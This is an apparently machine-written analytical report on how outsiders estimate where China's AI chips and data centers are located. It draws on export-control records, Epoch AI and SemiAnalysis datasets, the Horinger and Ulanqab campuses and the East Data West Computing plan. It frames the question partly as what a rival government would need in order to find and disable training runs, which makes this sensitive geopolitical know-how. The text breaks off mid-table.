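# Where China's frontier AI compute is located: public evidence, its gaps, and what they mean for a rival

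## What has to be located, and why it is hard

China's frontier AI compute is the specialised chips on which Chinese companies build and run their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The chips are in data centers, some in China and some abroad, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them at once to produce a leading model. Researchers outside China can estimate roughly how many of these chips the country has. It is much harder for them to find out where the chips are, and harder still to find out what any particular group of them is used for. They work from public evidence: company filings, customs records, news reports, and commercial satellite images.

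### Units of measurement

AI compute means the computing capacity of chips specialised for AI. Many data centers have hardly any of it because they mostly hold ordinary servers that run websites, payments and video. Headline figures for Chinese data centers usually combine the two kinds of capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and estimated that China's data centers of every kind total over 24 gigawatts. Only the United States has more. They note that published estimates of this total differ by a factor of fifteen, so even the size of the whole industry is uncertain.

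Counting AI chips is also misleading, because one chip may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of chips and data centers, converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that suits AI work. Huawei's Ascend 910C is equal to about 0.76 H100e, and Nvidia's more recent B200 and B300 to about 2.5 each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 (1.5 million against 5.9 million), but those chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power (880,000 H100e against 23 million).

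These figures are based on the chips' rated performance. They leave out memory, the network between chips and software quality, so two buildings with the same H100e could differ quite a lot in what a developer could train there. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their rating.

For buildings, the more convenient unit is IT power, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Satellite images can't show the chips, but they often show cooling equipment on the roof, and its size gives a rough idea of how much power the computers below use. To convert power to compute, an analyst must know or assume which chips are inside, because Nvidia's newest chips do more computing per megawatt than Huawei's.

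### Training and serving

Training, one of the two main uses of AI chips, sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running vast amounts of data through it. Frontier training means the largest training runs, which produce a developer's most capable models. The chips in a run must keep exchanging results, and as their number grows, more of them sit idle waiting for data. Developers therefore want the chips for one run close together, on a very fast network.

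Serving a model, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. The system first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes less arithmetic but requires repeatedly fetching the weights from memory. Huawei makes one version of its current chip, the Ascend 950PR, for the first stage and another, the 950DT, with faster memory. A single request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can spread serving across many sites.

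An outside observer has trouble telling the two jobs apart because they use some of the same equipment. Many AI chips can do either job, and a company can switch a hall full of them from one to the other without changing anything on the roof.

### The companies and their chips

Eight Chinese companies matter most in late 2026. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu each develop models and also rent out computing through cloud businesses. Their combined capital spending reached $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Huawei designs the Ascend chips and installs them in its own data centers. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu (maker of GLM) are younger, smaller firms whose main business is models. All three release models with weights that anyone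 may download.

An AI developer's name reveals little about where its computing takes place, because the owner of the chips, the operator of the building and the tenant who uses the computing are often three different companies. ByteDance is the extreme case. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of all the data center capacity delivered in China, and it rents nearly all of that from others. ByteDance is private and files no accounts with the American stock market regulator, and several of its largest landlords have never listed on an exchange either. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tour of a campus (a group of neighbouring buildings under one operator) in the city of Ulanqab that will have up to 800 megawatts of IT power. The campus's developer is building all four phases to order for two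 internet giants, but the site need not carry either company's name.

These companies run three broad sorts of chip. The first is domestic, mostly Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and now 950. The 950 is rated at about half an H100, lower than the 910C, because Huawei used less silicon in it, probably to get more working chips out of each wafer. The second is the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China under American export limits. The third is the stronger Nvidia chips that the United States controls, which Chinese companies have obtained under licence, through smugglers, or by renting time on machines abroad.

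Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. But this preference is an unreliable guide for telling training sites from serving sites. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that claim is plausible. Chip type therefore shows little more than that a hall of Ascends is less likely to be used for frontier training than a hall of Nvidia chips with the same H100e.

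### American export controls

American policy largely determines the mixture of chips. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the government halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. That December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200, under an arrangement that would give the United States 25%, according to the law firm Covington (2026). BIS began to consider licences for such chips case by case in January 2026, but Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to China. In May BIS clarified that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries also need a licence, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) reported.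 Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, at one data center or across several linked ones. The same rule extends licensing to chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

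Controls of this kind generate records that are easy to misread. In November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives released licensing data for the six months to May. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips and the government approved 879,000. Yet a Commerce official had testified in July that "very few" had gone out, and Nvidia says that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. China has also been admitting few of them. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, relays a report that the two companies received 10,000 each. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that their American licences are thought to cover up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of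 those chips must stay outside the mainland. Approvals are therefore a very poor measure of how many chips are in China, and licensing data also omit smuggled chips.

### Five questions

Discussions of Chinese AI compute often run together five questions that need different evidence:

1. How much AI compute does China have?
2. Where is it?
3. What is inside a given building?
4. Who uses it?
5. Does it train frontier models?

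Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is about as favourable a case as public evidence offers, yet it shows how little answering one of these questions helps with the next. Its location is certain. Chinese authorities held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and anyone can buy pictures of the site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, bought such pictures and found three zones of three-storey buildings that are nearly identical except for their roofs. The buildings in the north zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. An analyst who knew only that Huawei had an AI campus there, and counted buildings, would have overestimated its AI computing capacity.

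Four finished buildings in the other two zones do have dense cooling, enough for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power, and three of the four appear to be running. Cottier and Bye could not see the racks, so they worked out when each building began operating, assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them, and inferred the chips in each building from what Huawei was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the directory entry accompanying their study, also assumes that these buildings are as full as the surrounding district, where about 76% of racks are in use. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. The estimate is careful, but its 90% confidence interval, the range that the estimators think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, almost a fourfold difference.

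There is less evidence about who uses the chips and for what. Huawei owns them, but Cottier and Bye say only that the campus "likely serves a diverse set of end users and applications". Huawei's documents indicate that the servers suit both training and inference, which leaves open whether the campus is used for frontier training. The campus has enough chips for a large training run, but it could equally be answering chatbot queries for a hundred corporate customers, or doing both in proportions that change every month.

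Horinger also appears to hold only a small share of China's AI compute. It is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, although it has only about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips alone through 2025. That is roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total near two million H100e. Horinger would be about 4% of that.

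Even when reporting identifies a data center's location, user, chip type and chip count, it may not show where frontier training happens. DeepSeek is building a data center in Ulanqab that could reach about a gigawatt and begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, or roughly 80,000 H100e. The reporting also says that DeepSeek intends to use these chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. As things stand, DeepSeek's flagship data center would be the wrong place to look for its frontier training, though plans could change and these chips would fill only part of the site.

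### Why a rival government might ask

The United States restricts chip sales to keep its lead over China in AI, and it can hardly judge whether the restrictions work without some idea of how much AI compute China has. Governments that agreed to limit the largest training runs would want to check that the other side was complying. Some strategists have also proposed that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to disable them. An export-control official can do much of the job with national totals and a list of suspicious buyers, but a government that meant to disable a training run would have to find the right buildings and confirm that the run was in them.

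## Company and government records, and what has been withdrawn from view

Most data centers appear in documents before satellites can photograph them. A developer needs land, planning approval, a power connection and usually a loan, and in China each of these can put a document on a public website. A patient reader of Chinese can learn a lot from these documents about what companies intend to build, but it is much harder to learn which chips they installed, and hardest to learn who uses them.

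### What researchers read

The main records are investment approvals and local government notices, which usually give a project's cost, floor area and power. The news site Seetao described one such project in Tori County, in the far-western region of Xinjiang: a 2.2 billion yuan investment, a hall of 3,175 square metres, 10,544 kilowatts of power for the racks, and servers with mainly Nvidia equipment. The power figure sets a rough ceiling on the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server draws about as much again, so the hall could run about 7,400 of them. But "Nvidia equipment" could equally mean H20s, which have about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power. In that case the hall would contain far less AI compute than 7,400 H100s would provide.

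Energy and environmental reviews, where local officials publish them, help establish a site's expected electricity use and backup generators. Tenders, in which a buyer invites bids, reveal more about the chips because suppliers must know what to quote for. Data center landlords listed in New York report their capacity and new orders to investors.

The Top500, which has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, was another source on the biggest machines. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and the ranking depends on a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI work requires. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) could still calculate the number of AI chips in many of the machines by dividing the number of processor cores the owner reported by the number in each chip.

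### The largest public search

Their study is the main systematic attempt to find the world's AI supercomputers from public sources. It included only systems that sat on one campus and, when they started up, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100s, so the study excluded small clusters by design.

The team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. (A GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells.) It also searched country by country. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages, and a language model, GPT-4o, extracted the names and chip counts of any systems on them. After removing duplicates, the team had about 2,500 candidates, which people then checked by hand. Two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for systems in China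 and Hong Kong. The final analysis used 470 systems. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found between 10% and 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They arrived at this range by comparing their data with outside estimates of what chipmakers had produced and what companies had bought:

| What the team compared | Outside estimate | Share in the dataset |
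|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s worldwide | 2.5–4.5 million | 20–37% |
| Nvidia chips made for China (A800, H800, H20) | at least 1.2 million | about 2% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 43% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 310,000 | 3% |
| Tencent's Hopper chips | 230,000 | 0% |
| China's total 16-bit performance, end of 2024 | 725 exaflops | 20% |

(Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and the H20. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.)

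The last row seems inconsistent with the other Chinese rows. If the team found a fifth of China's computing, it should have found more than 3% of ByteDance's chips. The main explanation is that many Chinese entries have a performance figure but no chip type, so they count only towards the national total. The team also identified two Tencent systems but could not establish their hardware or speed. It knew of about 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns, but left them out because it was not sure they were all in one place. The outside estimates are also uncertain, and some contradict one another, but the gap between Meta and Tencent is far too wide for errors in the estimates to explain.

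The team also looked for the machine behind each of the 25 largest known Chinese training runs, which is a more important test for anyone trying to find frontier training. For nine of them, including the three largest (two versions of Zhipu's GLM-4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro), it found no candidate. For eight, it found a machine that the developer had probably used, but no report connecting that machine to the run. For four, it knew of the machine only because the developer had written about the training. Independent evidence pointed to a machine for only the remaining four, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The team could also establish a location for only some of the machines in the dataset.

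### Three problems with Chinese sources

Pilz and colleagues describe three difficulties that they met everywhere but especially often in China. The most basic is that official announcements leave out the type and number of chips. They may instead give a total speed without the numerical precision, and chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100, for example, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about twice as many at 8 bits.

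A second large survey, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), had the same problem. It was published by Strider, a private intelligence company, and SCSP, a Washington non-profit. The researchers searched for facilities that Chinese sources call an "intelligence computing center" or a "supercomputing center" and found at least one in every province-level region except Tibet. They identified 207 AI data centers belonging to Chinese organisations, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. The capacities they collected total more than 750 exaflops, whereas the Chinese government's 2025 target was 300 exaflops for all computing and 105 for AI.

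Strider and SCSP attribute the discrepancy partly to missing precision figures and partly to unfinished projects. The 106 operating centers account for about 350 of the 750 exaflops. That would match 350,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 175,000 at 8-bit. Both numbers are probably too high, because the researchers treated a center as operating once its first phase had opened and credited it with the computing capacity planned for its final phase.

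The second difficulty is that sources often report several sites together. A computing zone may contain several campuses with different owners, and the local authority publishes one total for all of them. That total is good enough for a national estimate but nearly useless for deciding which building to look at.

Chinese sources also often count racks, the cabinets that hold servers. A rack can hold ordinary web servers with no AI chips, a few servers with eight AI chips each, or one of Nvidia's newest systems, with 72 chips. There is no standard conversion from racks to chips, so a chip count based on an assumed conversion is in effect a guess.

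### Sources that disappeared

Some of the gaps are deliberate. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Chinese organisations that announced a powerful supercomputer were often added to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that American companies may not supply without a licence. The department added Sugon, a supercomputer maker, in 2019 and seven more supercomputing organisations in April 2021. Because publicity could mean losing American suppliers, Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022. The chip controls of October 2022 gave them another reason not to disclose their machines, particularly if they were using smuggled hardware.

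In May 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing had cut back foreign access to Chinese data partly because studies by American think tanks had alarmed senior officials. According to Bloomberg's summary, *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, the studies had used public local data to examine sensitive subjects such as cooperation between the military and private organisations. *China’s Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) names three services whose foreign subscribers had trouble renewing: Wind for economic data, Qichacha for company records, and CNKI for academic papers. One of the think tanks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), confirmed in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* that its own access to CNKI had changed that March. For locating data centers, the loss of company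 records probably matters most, because they help connect an obscure subsidiary that applies for land to the firm that controls it.

Another of the think tanks, the Center for a New American Security, replied in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that such restrictions make both countries less safe. The restrictions have since spread well beyond technology. The Dangerous Economist (2025), a blog, quotes a later *Journal* report that Beijing had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics and that economists were using substitutes such as satellite readings of night-time light.

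Visiting in person is a partial remedy at best. Online research will "never be able to match on-the-ground research", a researcher named Loeb complained in The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), but conditions for that research had been getting worse since before the pandemic. Access depends on the place, though, and SemiAnalysis's staff were able to tour a campus in Ulanqab in 2026.

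Researchers have responded by withholding information too. Pilz and colleagues redacted their method for finding Chinese systems because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had later lost their content or carried malware. Epoch AI hosts the dataset, and its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so that owners have less reason to take information down. A cluster listed at 10,000 chips could have anything from 9,500 to nearly 15,000. The public version also omits links to sources, and only researchers whom Epoch AI trusts may see the withheld details. This protects the evidence, but nobody else can check the Chinese entries or put them on a map.

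By 2026 Epoch AI had started naming Chinese sites in a database of the largest data centers, which has replaced its cluster dataset. Horinger is one of the named sites. Another is covered in the October 2026 entry *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which gives the landlord, the city and an estimate of 123,000 H100e. A likely reason for the change is that the power and compute estimates for these sites rest mainly on satellite images and Epoch AI's own model of cooling equipment, and Chinese officials cannot delete satellite images the way they can delete web pages.

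Secrecy has hidden less than one might expect, according to Pilz and colleagues. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number recovered in 2024. Their coverage, measured against estimates of national computing by the market research firm IDC, was 14% in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. They conclude that Chinese owners may well have become more secretive, but that this did not lower the study's coverage.

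That finding holds for total coverage, which may be the wrong thing to measure. A local government that wants tenants for its new computing center has a strong incentive to advertise it, but ByteDance has no such incentive. If the leading companies disclosed less while local governments announced more projects, total coverage would stay level even as the clusters most relevant to frontier training disappeared from public view. The figures for ByteDance and Tencent fit that pattern, but there are no comparable figures from earlier years to confirm it.

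### Planned chips and installed chips

Records also mislead by describing computers that do not exist. The best-known example began in July 2025, when Bloomberg published a study of investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from China's western deserts. According to The Decoder's summary, the reporters found plans for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s or H200s, which nobody could then legally export to China without an American licence. About 70% of the planned computing, or some 80,000 chips, was to go into a single compound in Yiwu, a county near the Gobi Desert. That would be enough for a very large training run. The documents occasionally named the intended user. Nyocor, an energy company, planned to begin with 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to a firm called Infinigence AI.

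No document explained how anyone would get the chips. According to extracts from its article on the link page skybrian-links, Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 restricted chips or could do so. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored, refused or cancelled its requests for interviews. People familiar with the American smuggling investigations said that they had not known about the building work in Xinjiang, and that they knew of no smuggling network able to deliver so many chips to one place. The Asia Business Daily's retelling is headlined *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, as if China already had the chips, although the article itself questions whether China could obtain them at all.

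Public reports only partly show what became of the plans. Deep News' *Xinjiang Industrial Parks Undergo Intelligent Transformation to Foster New Vitality*, from early 2026, reports that 17 computing companies had settled in Yiwu's computing zone by January, with 7,500 "P" in use and 14,500 being connected. P stands for petaflops, and an H100 delivers about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so Yiwu was using the equivalent of roughly 7,500 H100s, less than a tenth of what the filings implied. The article gives one total for all 17 companies and doesn't mention chip types, so it doesn't show whether any of the planned Nvidia chips arrived. Any that had not arrived by late 2025 may never do so, because the Yiwu compound has government backing and *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centers to use domestic chips.

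Other places are like Yiwu in this respect. Tori County (spelled "Tuoli" by Deep News) has a computing park with 75,000 P registered and 12,500 P active. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, reports that operating projects make up only 7.46% of planned computing investment in Inner Mongolia. An analyst who converted approvals directly into chips would overestimate by a factor of about six in Tori and thirteen in Inner Mongolia. Local officials gain from announcing large numbers, and nobody seems to correct the record when a project shrinks.

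Loan documents are better evidence, because a lender wants collateral that exists. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a second Bloomberg investigation, from November 2026. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan against a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Exporting Blackwell chips to China has always required an American licence. Reporters entered the rack's serial number, which was in the filing, in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. A second borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s at the same Shanghai site.

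Public records rarely place specific restricted chips at a specific site, as these do. But the rack and the H200 servers together amount to perhaps 450 H100e, less than 1% of Horinger's compute. How the rack got to China remains unclear, and Gigabyte would not say who first bought it. Companies that pay cash for their chips leave no such filing, and the big internet companies seldom need to borrow against a single rack.

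### Landlords and tenants

By September 2026 the most detailed account of China's data centers was a commercial database of individual facilities sold by SemiAnalysis. Everlyn and colleagues introduced its Chinese part, which covers over 1,000 facilities run by more than 60 operators and totaling over 24 gigawatts. That total excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects that have a delivery date and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. Including them would triple it, so some of the fifteenfold disagreement among published estimates probably comes from counting planned facilities as built.

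SemiAnalysis says its worldwide *Datacenter Industry Model* combines property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. Everlyn and colleagues say they built the Chinese version to the same standard. It lists a tenant for each building, which the free sources do not. Any rival government could presumably buy a subscription. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often the listed tenant is right, because the companies concerned do not confirm it.

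Tenants such as ByteDance, which rents a fifth of the country's capacity, are hard to identify. The developer applies for the land and the electricity, so the approvals name the developer or a subsidiary set up for the project, while the tenant signs a private contract. A listed tenant's accounts show how much it spends on leases, but seldom where. If the landlord is listed, it has to tell investors something about its orders. If both companies are private, neither has to publish anything.

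GDS and VNET, the only Chinese data center landlords with shares listed in the United States, signed large orders totaling 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. Yet Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the two have won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba have placed since 2024. The rest went to landlords that American investors, and researchers who use the same disclosures, cannot follow in the same way. These include state telecom companies, which own about a third of national capacity.

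Even a publicly listed data-centre operator may not identify its customers. VNET has described its campus in Ulanqab as oriented towards large language models and has said that it handles training-related requests. That is more than most operators disclose, but Epoch AI still says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips there.

Even a complete list of ByteDance's leases would not show where its AI chips are. Epoch AI's estimates for the Ulanqab campus imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. At that rate, the roughly two million H100e in China at the end of 2025 would need 3.6 gigawatts in total, or less if many were Nvidia's more efficient chips. ByteDance alone seems to rent nearly 5 gigawatts, a fifth of the 24 gigawatts, so much of its space must hold ordinary servers or nothing yet. Everlyn and colleagues list AI capacity among the layers they still intend to add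 to the model.

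## What the East Data West Computing plan reveals about location

Chinese companies keep their leases private, but the national policy on where they build is public. East Data West Computing (*dongshu xisuan*) is the government's programme for moving computing from crowded eastern cities to inland regions with cheap land and spare electricity. The government has published a list of the places where it wants large data centers. Someone trying to locate frontier training might reasonably hope to use this list as a guide.

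### The original design

The programme grew out of a 2020 government guideline. Work on the computing hubs officially began in May 2021, and Xinhua's *China accelerates construction of integrated big data center* (2021) lists the criteria for choosing regions as abundant renewable energy and a favourable climate and geology. The detailed implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, created eight national hubs. Four are regions with many users: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, have fewer users but plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate.

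Planners marked out ten clusters within the hubs, and construction started in February 2022, according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022). A cluster here is a zone for data centers, not a group of connected chips.

The government influences where data centers are built mainly through energy. Shortages of land and power had limited new data centers in the east, and the 2021 plan offers to help projects inside a cluster get an energy quota. The western sites also save on cooling. Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, averages 8.8°C.

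This design did not include AI training. The planners wanted the western hubs to take work that can wait, and listed background processing, offline analysis, and storage and backup. They mentioned AI only as inference, which they grouped with telemedicine and video calls as work that needs a quick response. The state telecom companies planned accordingly. 天翼云 (2022), China Telecom's cloud business, described its parks in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou as national bases for backup and offline analysis.

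The planners also had much smaller data centers in mind. Xinhua wrote in 2022 that one "mega" data center could use nearly 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 11 megawatts of continuous power. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) puts the annual consumption of a one-gigawatt data center at 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, nearly ninety times as much.

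### How AI changed the plan

In October 2022, soon after construction began, the United States restricted chip sales to China. A month later, ChatGPT set off a race to build large models. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by the German China research institute MERICS, describes the national computing network as partly a response to the American controls, because officials wanted to use scarce chips more efficiently for training. More than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centers by March 2023, many of them outside the western hubs.

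National policy caught up later that year, when MIIT, the industry ministry, set goals for AI computing in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. In December five agencies issued a plan to deepen East Data West Computing. In an interview reposted by a local government (鄂温克族自治旗人民政府, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运*, 2024), an official of the National Data Administration said the hubs should now gather ordinary computing, AI computing and supercomputing. This made the hubs more important, but an address in one became less informative because the site could now hold almost any kind of computer.

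The Chinese government issued the firmest rules in July 2024, in its *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*. New large data centers should go first to the hub clusters, and the hub regions were to receive over 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. New data centers in hubs had to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Their power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total electricity to what its computers use, had to be 1.2 or lower, so cooling and other overheads could add at most 20% to the computers' own consumption.

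The renewable rule does little to help find a site. Operators can meet it by buying certificates (The Star, *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, 2026), so a compliant data center need not be near a wind farm.

The 2024 rules instruct local governments to speed up energy reviews for computing centers that belong to a national scheme for siting major AI facilities. This clause would interest a searcher more than the hub map. The government evidently keeps some list of favoured AI projects, but the rules don't identify them.

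More than half of China's pipeline of data center projects is now in the north and northwest, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star about research that BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, published in September 2026. BloombergNEF expects that area to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028, and thinks it could have a third of the country's working capacity by 2030. These figures cover data centers of every kind. They imply that most working capacity will still be elsewhere in 2030, and the northern share is much smaller today.

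State companies may build much of the next round of data centers. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a draft five-year plan for linked computing hubs in which firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers. Large projects already need national approval before construction, according to BloombergNEF, so Beijing should have a fairly complete register of big sites even if outsiders do not.

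### Ulanqab and Horinger

Inner Mongolia is the most visible example of AI computing growing in a region the plan covers. China Daily reports that the region had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing in May 2026, about a seventh of China's total. If those are 16-bit petaflops, they equal nearly 300,000 H100e, which would put the national total at about 2.1 million. This is close to the two million H100e that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for the end of 2025. The match may be partly luck, because the official figure doesn't specify the precision, but it makes the one-seventh share believable.

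About 92% of the region's AI computing is in what officials call the Horinger cluster. Horinger is a county just south of Hohhot, the regional capital, and Huawei's campus is there. But the official cluster also includes the data center parks of Ulanqab, a separate city roughly halfway between Hohhot and Zhangjiakou, so a report of chips "in the Horinger cluster" could refer to either place.

The Horinger side has a long history of ordinary computing. China Telecom began building there in 2011, and China Mobile followed. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, a post on the blog sinocities, lists planned data centers for three national banks alongside those of Huawei and the cloud company UCloud. It found that, as of 2024, Hohhot relied more on state telecoms and banks, while Ulanqab attracted more private investment. Huawei's campus is the obvious candidate for training at Horinger, but Cottier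 and Bye found that public evidence does not show who uses it.

Ulanqab has grown much faster. Its data centers used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85% on a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. That is an average of about 920 megawatts. The city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. Alibaba's cloud business, which arrived in 2020, operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus there in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts.

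Developers then signed for a great deal more. 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, gives the planned size of five computing centers that companies agreed to build in late August:

| Company | Planned capacity |
|---|---|
| VNET | 2 GW |
| Zhonglian Yungang | 1.5 GW |
| GLP | 1.3 GW |
| Chindata | 1 GW |
| Huayi Yunlian | 0.5 GW |

The signed total is 6.3 gigawatts, nearly seven times the city's average power draw in the first half of the year. In October workers were building 22 projects in a single development zone. The signed total is somewhat suspect, because Trivium China found that only about 7% of Inner Mongolia's planned computing investment is in operation.

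Several sources do connect Ulanqab with training. In 2025 the city adopted a three-year plan to become a base for both training and inference, and VNET says its existing campus there handles training-related requests. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that AI training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users. Wang added that clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips had moved west of the Hu Huanyong Line, which separates China's densely populated east from its sparsely populated west. Wang's account is informed, since Alibaba trains frontier models, but Alibaba Cloud also has a commercial interest in promoting Ulanqab because it has capacity to sell there. Wang did not identify a building or a model.

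### DeepSeek's gigawatt

DeepSeek's plan is the best-documented case of a frontier developer building inland. The first sign was the company's own advertisements in April 2026 for senior jobs in Ulanqab, which paid up to 30,000 yuan a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Bloomberg reported the gigawatt plan on July 30, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026).

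News of the order for 160,000 Huawei chips emerged in September. 快科技 puts its nominal price at over 40 billion yuan, or about 250,000 yuan a chip, and TechNode reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Apart from the job advertisements, all this comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

Details can get garbled when reports are retold. Caixin's AI-written English summary lists DeepSeek among companies that "have built computing infrastructure" in Ulanqab, but Bloomberg's sources did not expect even partial operation before late 2027.

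The Huawei chips are meant for inference. DeepSeek has tried training on Huawei hardware but still relies on Nvidia chips for training, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. Its current training therefore takes place elsewhere, and none of these reports gives the location. The Star also reports that Zhipu, under its international name Z.AI, is building a data center of at least a gigawatt in the same part of China, but doesn't say what it will run there.

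### The other clusters

There is less evidence about the remaining clusters, and it is often older. The table combines the sinocities survey, which describes the clusters as of 2024, with Xinhua's 2022 account and Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

| Area | Who builds there | Intended use, and any link to training |
|---|---|---|
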